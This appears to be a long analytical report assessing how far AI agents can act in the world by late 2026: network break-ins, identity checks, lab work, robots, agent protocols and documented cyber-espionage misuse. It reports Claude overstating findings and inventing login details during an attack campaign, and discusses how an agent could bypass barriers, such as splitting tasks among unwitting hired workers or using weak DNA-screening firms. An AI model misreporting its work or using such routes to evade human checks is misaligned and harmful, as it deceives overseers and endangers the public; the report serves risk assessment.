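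OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Even if a system's owners noticed a breach within 10 days, the median that Air and colleagues cite, an agent that needs hours to take over a network could finish long before then.

### Which barriers still hold

Simple CAPTCHAs no longer reliably stop the best agents, and neither do networks that nobody is monitoring, even well-built ones. CAPTCHAs that check how the puzzle is solved stopped most attempts by models from early 2026, but they probably stop fewer attempts by newer models. Phone verification can keep an agent out of a particular service, but it is much less useful when the agent can use a different service instead.

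Know-your-customer (KYC) checks at banks and payment firms are probably the strongest automated barrier against an agent acting alone. The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a 2025 simulation and what banks can do beyond checking a document. Requiring more firms to check identity would matter most where an agent can't switch to another provider.

The break-ins fit poorly with the prediction that agents master structured steps before opposed ones. By November 2026 agents could take over a hardened network, which an opponent had designed to resist them, but there was still no evidence that they could pass a bank's identity check. Whether the opponent responds during the attempt may be a more useful distinction. A fixed defence gives an agent time to learn, and a security team or fraud investigator can cut that time short. This distinction is imperfect too, because the stricter CAPTCHAs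 are also fixed programs and agents failed them most of the time.

The missing experiment would test the Astra models on a range like Zero Energy with and without a competent security team on duty. If their success rates dropped sharply with the team present, live defence would still be a major barrier. If the rates barely changed, the remaining protection would depend mainly on restricting access to the models. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will separate breaking in from moving around inside, which would correct the setup error but wouldn't by itself add an opponent.

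## Do physical steps still hold agents back?

Physical steps still hold agents back, but less than they did in 2025. Agents can now program an off-the-shelf robot in minutes and design proteins that work in laboratory tests. They still have trouble controlling moving objects, and they mostly depend on people to carry out laboratory work and provide the equipment.

### Why laboratory work is hard

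Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't easily write it down. Examples are measuring a tiny volume of liquid accurately and noticing that cells look unhealthy. A model advising a beginner can't demonstrate the movements involved, and its only information about the work is what the beginner describes or photographs. The beginner is in effect the model's interface to the laboratory, and may not know what to report.

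Feedback from lab work is also slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), beginners assembled pieces of DNA and sent samples away for checking, with results within 24 hours. At one round a day, the eight-week study allowed a few dozen rounds at most, while a coding agent can run that many software tests in an hour.

Laboratory results can be hard to interpret. Everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. An experiment that fails because of a contaminated sample can look much like one that fails because the idea was wrong. Mistakes also use up materials, and a researcher whose cells have died has to grow new ones.

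Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on real laboratories.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public test of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

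The participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Together, these tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed all three.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
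|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the main result is very imprecise. The interval includes a large drop in the success rate with AI, no difference (a ratio of 1), and a success rate more than two and a half times as high.

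The researchers planned the trial for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It therefore gives some evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

The secondary results mostly favour AI. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. People with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner. They were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

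The researchers combined the data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helps modestly, but this evidence is weaker than a planned analysis would provide, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, once they had seen the low completion rates.

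The participants' habits suggest that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to it. Those who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells. An interface that monitored the person's hands and flagged mistakes might help more than the same model did through a chat window.

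### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

Some failures that looked physical were digital. For the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set the researchers supplied. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that the physical work was the main difficulty.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) reached a different conclusion from the participants' notebooks and chat records. Many participants had asked for several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 succeeded (41%), nearly double the earlier rate.

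If all 60 people who asked for materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, roughly 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The true number might be lower, because those who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Still, better models could improve results a lot even if no one's laboratory skills improved.

Choosing fragments also complicates the claim about interfaces, because mid-2025 models often chose wrongly even though the sequences were text on a screen and the correct choice could be checked. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, and that they handle badly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did.

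The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a beginner could do with a model from late 2026. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that worked with RAND on the reanalysis, reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model beat every earlier one on three of four tests of biological knowledge. GPT-6 Astra is newer still. But these tests are digital, and the trial's results are a reason not to assume that high scores lead to success at the bench.

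Agents also remain poor at some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The researchers graded the answers against criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of them. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints helped, so the agents often had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it. A beginner, however, is unlikely to know which hint to give.

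*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), argues that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, contrary to the common view that inexperience protects against misuse. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be much harder. But over 90% of participants in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided.

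In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results make an uplift that large unlikely for the models of that time.

### Designing proteins on a computer

Agents have advanced faster on the parts of biology that they can do on a computer. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026), OpenAI describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Scientists previously needed specialised biology models for this.

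In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for every target. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

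The success rate was much higher when GPT-6 models changed existing proteins. They redesigned the binding regions of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still attached to their targets. In a similar test on parts of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 versions (66%) still attached.

Protein designers can test many candidates at once, so a hit rate of 11% can be enough to find one that works. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of working, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time (1 − 0.891^20). Hit rates differ between targets, so some would need far larger batches. Beginners in a laboratory can't repeat their attempts as easily, because each one takes days of their own work.

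Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a useful drug, or towards anything harmful. The models just had to design the proteins, because a skilled partner, the protein company Onava, worked with OpenAI to make and test them in the laboratory.

### Laboratories that run from code

A cloud laboratory offers that kind of help as a service. The customer writes an experiment as code, and robots and technicians carry it out at a central site. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for automated research, gives the example of an agent that learned a cloud laboratory's programming language from its documentation and then ran chemical reactions from start to finish. The agent could do this physical task through a documented interface.

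Cloud laboratories remove the need for manual skill, but only for the experiments their equipment supports. Most laboratory instruments still lack a standard way for software to control them, and adding one takes a lot of work. Robots and sample-handling equipment are also still fairly inflexible. The same coverage problem held back command-line agents on desktop tasks.

Automation doesn't make the results easier to judge either. One automated laboratory reported dozens of newly made materials, but later analysis showed that many were versions of materials already known. The laboratory's automated analysis was worse than an expert would have accepted, and one of the materials had been in the system's training data. The results were clear, but some were wrong, and as Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out, these mistakes didn't require any fault in the robots.

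According to the same roadmap, as of July 2026 no AI system had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it in its own experiments from start to finish. The systems that reasoned most independently still relied on people to run the experiments. Misuse requires less, because someone who wants to repeat known work doesn't need to discover anything.

### Hiring people

Agents can also pay people to do physical work. Through RentAHuman and similar services, an agent can hire someone for an errand by sending a message and a payment. This works best for jobs that most adults can do and that are easy to confirm, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building.

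Skilled work is harder to buy this way. The Hong trial gives a rough idea of what might happen if an agent hired untrained people for laboratory work, because its participants were also beginners relying on a model for advice. They had eight weeks, good equipment and staff who wanted them to stay safe, and about 5% completed the core tasks. An agent that hired a trained technician would do better, but the technician would be more likely to understand what the work is for.

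Unlike a robot arm, hired people can ask questions, refuse or call the police. An agent could reduce this risk by dividing a job among several people so that each sees only an innocent part. It would then have to coordinate them and check their work from a distance, with slow and unreliable feedback. The number of workers registered on a marketplace is therefore a poor measure of what agents can accomplish through it. The share of jobs that workers complete correctly and the share of suspicious jobs they refuse would be much better measures.

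### Robots

Robots could remove the need for a willing person. Anthropic has tested Claude twice with a dog-sized, four-legged robot. In the first experiment, in August 2025, two teams of staff with no robotics expertise had to connect to the robot, read its sensors, program its movements and get it to fetch a beach ball. One team had Claude Opus 4.1 and the other had only the internet. Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone, and got stuck connecting to the robot.

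In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could do most of them alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, gave the first instruction and approved commands. These are the times for the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
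| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | under 10 minutes |

Each condition had only one team, so the comparison between the teams is weak evidence. The change between the two years is too large to dismiss for that reason. Ilie and colleagues attribute it to general improvements in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to train them for robotics.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. To succeed, it needed to detect that the ball was going off course, identify the cause and adjust the next push while the ball kept moving. People managed this with a hand controller after some practice.

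These results fit the claim about interfaces well. The tasks that went almost forty times faster than for the team without Claude were finding the right software, connecting to sensors and writing code. The only task the agent still failed was the one in which the physical world moved while the agent was deciding. This limit may not last. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch, and Ilie and colleagues think that current models very probably could with more time and better supporting software. Neither experiment tested the lowest level of control, such as how the robot moves its legs.

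Aggarwal and Welleck went further in turning the physical world into an interface. Each of the four programs from their comparison of screens and APIs showed a scene on a screen, with buttons for moving around or selecting things. In 2026, their screen-operating agent used these programs to win prizes in four competitions in embodied AI, the study of agents that perceive and act in physical surroundings. The researchers kept the agent's design the same across competitions and changed only the program it operated.

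| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's main score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Select part of an object in a 3D scan | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark described objects in a video | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Find a place by talking to a guide | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Find a described place in a 3D scene | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

All four competitions tested navigation or perception. The agent never picked anything up, and the scenes paused while it decided what to do. Specialised models in the program also did some of the hard work by tracing an object's outline after the agent clicked on it. The winning score for selecting parts of objects was only about 26 out of 100, so even finding the right handle on a drawer remains difficult.

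Aggarwal and Welleck ran one small simulated test of object handling with two robot arms. They trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, on 1,000 demonstrations of two tasks. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for a specialised robot model with the same training. This suggests that general models may not need a special design to control robots. But a success rate near 56% would be far too low for long laboratory procedures. A sequence of five independent handling steps, each with a 56% chance of success, would work about 6% of the time (0.56^5).

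### The firms that make DNA and run the equipment

In biology, the physical difficulty is mostly shifting to whoever runs the equipment. A cloud laboratory's robots and technicians supply the manual skill, so the customer doesn't need it, but the laboratory still has to accept the order. If the laboratory checks its orders, which it may not, the obstacle can become the chance that someone refuses the order.

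DNA synthesis firms have the most established checks of this kind. They make DNA to order from a sequence the customer submits. A firm that screens its orders compares the sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who is buying. Automation weakens this barrier less than it weakens the need for manual skill, because the firm sees the sequence whether a person or an agent designed it and whether the order arrives through a website or an API. The Hong trial didn't test this barrier, since the researchers supplied the DNA.

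Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe commercial gene synthesis as self-regulating, and say that screening at the boundary between digital design and physical work remains largely voluntary. This is partly why screening is far from complete. The weakest firm also matters more than the average one. If nine firms out of ten screened perfectly, they would stop nearly everyone who picked a firm at random, but hardly anyone who knew to use the tenth.

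Better protein design could also weaken checks that look only for similarity to known sequences. The antibody results show that models can change part of a protein while keeping its ability to attach to a target. Those changes affected limited regions, so they don't show that a model could disguise a whole dangerous protein. But they suggest that screeners will increasingly need to predict what a sequence does, as well as check what it resembles.

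Safeguards at cloud laboratories are less developed. A customer can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, so it is unclear whose rules apply. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite proposals for customer identity checks and for a security consortium of cloud laboratories, modelled on the one in gene synthesis. In their roadmap, screening at the boundary between digital design and physical work is a first-year target. The checks would be easiest to introduce while there are still few cloud laboratories, before customers can readily switch to one that doesn't screen.

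Checks on remote laboratories wouldn't stop a person who has a private laboratory and uses AI only for advice. Better models do lower the physical barrier for that person, to the extent that it consists of bad plans and unnoticed mistakes. The DNA order may then be the only point where an outside firm could notice the work.

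## What do agent protocols standardise, and which obstacles do they remove?

Agent protocols have mostly removed the need to build a separate connection between each agent and each service, and they have made some payments easier. They don't settle who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone should trust it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a travel website online. The agent has to find hosting and a domain name, show who it is acting for, pay, and get the site running. It also buys weather data, orders printed leaflets and passes the route planning to another company's agent. By late 2026, nearly every part of this job has its own standard, though no single standard covers all of it.

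### Finding a service

A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. It doesn't see the results, so it has to guess what happened (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Developers could give a model tools, but each pair of agent and tool might need its own kind of connection (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). For our website, a developer would have had to read the hosting company's documentation and write code to turn the model's output into the right requests.

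The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives these connections a common format. The hosting company runs a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, such as one for creating a project or one for deleting it. The agent's software requests a list of the tools and receives each one's name and the inputs it takes.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026. Each request now includes the protocol version and the name and abilities of the agent's software, so the two sides no longer need an opening exchange or a continuing session. The project reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer's automated systems can download the same kit many times. Agents now make nearly 20%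 of the monthly interactive queries at Honeycomb, a software monitoring company, which is better evidence of use. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

MCP lets an agent see what a server offers, but the agent usually depends on its user, a public registry or a company's catalogue to find the server.

### Twenty agents and 500 services

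Without a shared standard, connecting 20 agents to 500 services takes 20 × 500 = 10,000 connectors. With one, each agent and each service needs to implement the standard only once, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520 implementations. Adding another agent would then take one more implementation instead of 500 more connectors.

The real saving is smaller, because few agents need every service and some services don't adopt the standard. If only half of the 500 services adopted it, the total would be 20 + 250 + (20 × 250) = 5,270, which is more than half of the original work.

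Some of the remaining work is also harder than the arithmetic implies. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, or controlling who may use which tools. They still have to decide this when requests share a common format.

For a single agent, the standard changes who does the work more than how much there is. Connecting one agent to five services takes five connectors without a standard. A standard raises that to six pieces of work, but the services' owners do five of them, leaving only one for the agent's developer. This reduces the work for developers with harmful aims too.

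### Showing whom the agent acts for

When an agent sends a request to a website, the site's operator may want to know which company's software sent it and which person it is for. Different standards address these two questions.

Websites have usually recognised automated software by the name it gives, which anyone can copy, or by its network address. An address doesn't clearly identify who is running software on rented cloud servers, because several companies may have some claim to it. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare (an internet infrastructure company) and Google, describe a replacement called Web Bot Auth.

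The company behind the agent publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and adds the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. It can then recognise later requests from the same sender, even if the two had no prior arrangement.

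A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key published at that address. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A blocked sender can set up a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this because they designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The personal blog post *web-bot-auth* reports that the working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but the September text was still a working document. Cloudflare already checks Web Bot Auth signatures in its firewall.

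To act for a person, an agent once needed that person's password or an access token they had copied from a settings page. OAuth, a standard much older than AI agents, lets the person sign in and grant a program limited access instead. Even with OAuth, a website may still need to tell the user's own actions from the agent's. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, has set up a working group on this problem, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

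### Opening an account

In April 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe introduced a protocol for getting the account and access token that a cloud API requires. Cloudflare (2026) describes how an agent can use it to open an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put a website online.

The agent requests a catalogue of services and picks domain registration. Stripe then confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare and sends a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the user without the agent seeing the card number. If the user has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns an access token.

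A person still has to do several things:

- sign in to Stripe
- accept Cloudflare's terms of service
- add a payment method, if Stripe doesn't already have one
- approve the agent's access, if they already have a Cloudflare account

After that, the agent needs no further human action. By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month per provider, so an agent using ten providers could spend up to $1,000 a month.

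A similar arrangement lets Cloudflare customers create databases with PlanetScale. They connect their PlanetScale account, and the charges go to the payment method they already use with Cloudflare. Supabase, which also hosts databases, plans for its MCP tools to prompt the user to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it.

Under the Cloudflare protocol, a new customer skips Cloudflare's sign-up page, including any CAPTCHA on it. The agent relies instead on a Stripe account that a person has opened and signed in to. This makes signing up much easier for an agent with a willing user, including a criminal one, but not for an agent that has nobody to sign in for it.

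The strength of the check also depends on who vouches for the user. Stripe is the first company to do this, but Cloudflare says that any platform with signed-in users can do the same. If some platforms check their users less carefully than Stripe does, people who want to avoid scrutiny can use those instead.

### Paying for goods

To order the leaflets, an agent used to have to fill in a checkout page, and somebody had to trust it with a card number. The *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, which Stripe built with OpenAI and Meta, replaces the page with a series of messages. The agent creates a checkout session with the items and the delivery address. The shop returns the tax and shipping options, the agent chooses an option, and the shop recalculates the total. The agent then pays with a token that carries a spending allowance, as OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* describes.

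Shops have been slow to let agents complete purchases this way. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, the first big product to use the protocol, closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had used it, according to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026) explains that OpenAI now helps people find products and leaves checkout to the merchant. The protocol continues, and its latest version is from April 2026.

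None of these messages proves that the user wanted this particular order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which came from Google, adds that proof through mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorised. One mandate covers the goods and another the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways to use them.

If the user is present, they review and approve the final order. If they will be away, they approve limits in advance, such as a maximum price. They do this on a screen that no language model controls, and the signed limits name the agent's own key. The agent later finds a printer, receives an order signed by the shop, and signs a mandate for that exact order. The shop and the payment firms use ordinary code, not a language model, to check both signatures and confirm that the order is within the limits.

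This reduces the number of human approvals from one per purchase to one per set of limits. Wide limits give the agent more freedom, so the protection depends on how carefully the user sets them. The protocol is at an early stage. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, where a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using it as a starting point for a wider standard.

### Paying a fraction of a cent

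Weather data raises a different problem, because a single request might cost a tenth of a cent. Card payments commonly carry a fixed fee of about $0.30 and take one to three business days to settle, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026). The fee would be 300 times the price of the data. An agent would normally have needed a subscription, so it would have had to open an account first.

With x402, a protocol that began at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, the agent requests the data and the server replies with its payment terms and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The agent's software signs an authorisation to pay, usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network's fee, and the server sends the data.

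In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body to manage the protocol. The body's 40 members at launch included Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon's cloud business. The protocol now supports cards as well as stablecoins.

Actual use is much lower than the number of payments suggests. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days up to June 2026. They totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those may be a platform's ordinary internal bookkeeping, but they aren't evidence of agents buying from independent sellers.

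Inflating the payment count is cheap because the facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. They put independent activity between $188,000 and $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure is the amount that clearly reached a service in the main catalogue, and the upper figure is the amount that nobody can prove was manufactured.

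The catalogue also has far fewer working sellers than it appears to. Its 25,163 offers on Base share just 811 recipients, only 249 of which had ever earned $10 or more. When the researchers tested the 910 websites behind the offers, 52% still returned a request for payment. An agent searching the catalogue would often find duplicates or services that no longer work.

### Running the website

Once the agent has an account, it can build the site through MCP. It sends a request with a tool's name and inputs, and receives a structured reply. If the server needs a confirmation or a missing detail, it returns a reply marked "input required". The agent's software gets the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. Supabase plans to use this feature for its cost confirmations.

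Uploading the site's pictures still takes custom work, because MCP has no standard way to transfer large files. A draft extension would send these files directly to storage without passing them through the model. The user would have to approve each transfer. If no user is present, the agent would apply its own policy to decide whether to allow it.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. It can tell an agent how a particular company launches a website, which tools don't do. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) gives the example of a skill that explains how an organisation prepares a release, checks that its service is working and reverses a bad update, while an MCP server provides the live connection. Before skills, the user had to repeat these instructions or the model had to work out a procedure each time.

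Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. More than 40 products now support it, according to MemoryPlugin's *Agent skills, explained*. The standard takes only a few minutes to read, and Willison's *Agent Skills* (2025) calls it heavily under-specified. Skills that work in one product may therefore behave differently in another.

*Externalization in LLM Agents*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), argues that skills make agents more reliable by letting them combine tested procedures instead of improvising. The benefit probably depends on what the skill contains. In the June 2026 tests of screen agents, written directions saved time but barely raised success rates. Ready-made scripts may help more, as the worm's installation tools did.

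### Passing work to another agent

An agent can hand a task such as route planning to another company's agent. Engineers previously had to write custom code for each such pair of agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2), but with a shared standard each agent needs only one connection.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, provides that standard. Each agent publishes an agent card at a fixed location on its website, listing what it can do, where to send requests and how to sign in. Our agent sends a message describing the routes it needs, and the other agent usually opens a task with its own number. The task moves through defined states, such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and the finished routes come back as a separate item called an artifact (Ghumare,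 *A2A v1.0*, 2026).

A2A gives the exchange a clearly defined interface even when the work itself is ambiguous. Our agent has no access to the other agent's model, memory or tools. It gets a clear error if it tries to cancel a finished task, but the protocol doesn't show whether the routes are any good.

The first stable version of A2A came out in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations support the standard. Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps, and WeChat is adopting it so that assistants can start messages and calls. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has managed MCP since Anthropic donated it in December 2025.

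### What 177,000 tools do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the largest study of agent tools, shows what developers have connected through MCP. Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, projects that no other user had marked as interesting, and entries that weren't really MCP servers, Stein was left with 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools.

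Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each tool by whether it mainly reads information, analyses it or changes something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 81% of them.

| What the tool does | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads information | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses information | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Takes action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

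Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show only that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the servers and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The figures also exclude servers that run remotely, and may mostly reflect what developers were trying out.

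Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. MCP standardises how the agent connects to these tools, but the agent still has to work through an ordinary screen and deal with all the problems of the websites it uses. Growth in MCP is therefore not the same as growth in structured interfaces.

About 18% of the tools support business management, finance or customer service, but this category includes harmless tools such as spreadsheets. A narrower count found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, or about 8% of all the servers in the study. This 34-fold rise is close to the 36-fold growth in the total number of tools over about the same period. Payment tools have spread quickly because MCP has, and there is little sign that they are spreading faster than other tools.

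AI now also helps build the connectors. The share of new servers with clear signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents can easily write their own connectors, needing 10,000 of them is a much smaller obstacle, and a shared standard saves less work than that number suggests.

### What still depends on people

In the website example, the user remains the customer throughout, because they hold the accounts, accept the terms and own the card. None of these standards gives an agent its own legal identity. The closest is x402. Its payment record doesn't show who controls a wallet, so a seller that asks only for payment may never learn whether a person is involved. Sellers that need a known customer, such as banks, still need a person or company.

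The standards don't settle liability either. Suppose the agent orders 500 leaflets with the wrong dates, at a price within the user's limits. The signed mandates and receipts can show what the user approved and what the printer sold, but they don't determine who pays for new leaflets. AP2 leaves dispute handling out of its specification.

Trust remains a problem because companies write the agent cards that describe their own agents. Ghumare compares the examples on these cards to product copy. A2A now allows signed cards, which make it harder to impersonate another company's agent, but a dishonest company can still sign a false description of its own.

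For agents that can already use websites through a screen, a standard format mainly saves time and money. Standardising account opening is a bigger change, because the agent no longer has to get through a sign-up page that may have been designed to keep programs out. The agent still needs a person whom Stripe or a similar company will vouch for.

| Obstacle | Effect of the standards | What remains difficult |
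|---|---|---|
| Format of requests | Removed where both sides support the standard | Services that haven't adopted it |
| Discovery | Removed once the agent has a server or catalogue | Duplicate and dead listings |
| Integration work | Mostly removed | Controlling who may use which tools |
| Payment | Reduced | Someone must provide the money, and few sellers take part |
| Legal identity | Left standing | A person or company must hold the account |
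| Liability | Left standing | Signed records don't decide who bears a loss |
| Trust | Left standing | A verified sender can still be dishonest or incompetent |

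## Have standard interfaces made misuse easier?

Standard interfaces have probably made some misuse easier, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Attackers used MCP in at least one major espionage campaign. Other attackers have succeeded without it, and the model and the harness seem to have mattered more than the protocol.

### How a connector could help an attacker

An attacker who wants a model to run a dozen security tools has to connect them to the model. MCP saves attackers the most work when somebody else has already written the servers, as it does for honest developers.

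A connector could also let one person run more agents, because results go straight to the agent and nobody has to copy them between programs. If people do 20% of the work in an operation and agents do the rest, the same staff could in principle run five times as many operations as they could by hand, or ten times as many if people do only 10%.

Standard interfaces may make misuse easier mainly by making tools easier to copy. Once someone publishes a working set of tools in a standard format, an attacker can download it and use it with a different model. This might give an unskilled attacker tools they could never have built, while saving a skilled group only a few days.

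### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the main documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' systems. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

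Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from research to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, far faster than a person could.

The campaign was highly automated, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the group got into about one target in seven. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, claiming to have login details that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time automation had saved.

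The group mostly used ordinary open-source security tools, which its own software connected to Claude through several MCP servers. Anthropic concluded that this custom development "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". MCP was therefore central to the system, but the attackers still had to do a lot of integration work. The figures all come from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not what else the group used.

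### What attackers used in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes several of the connections between Claude and the attackers' tools:

| Operation | How Claude was connected | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Skills for Claude Code | Over 20 organisations targeted, and email records taken from at least 8 |
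| Chinese-speaking group, probably in Changsha | Tool servers and many parallel agents | About 50 organisations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Scripts that the agents wrote and ran | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software provider |
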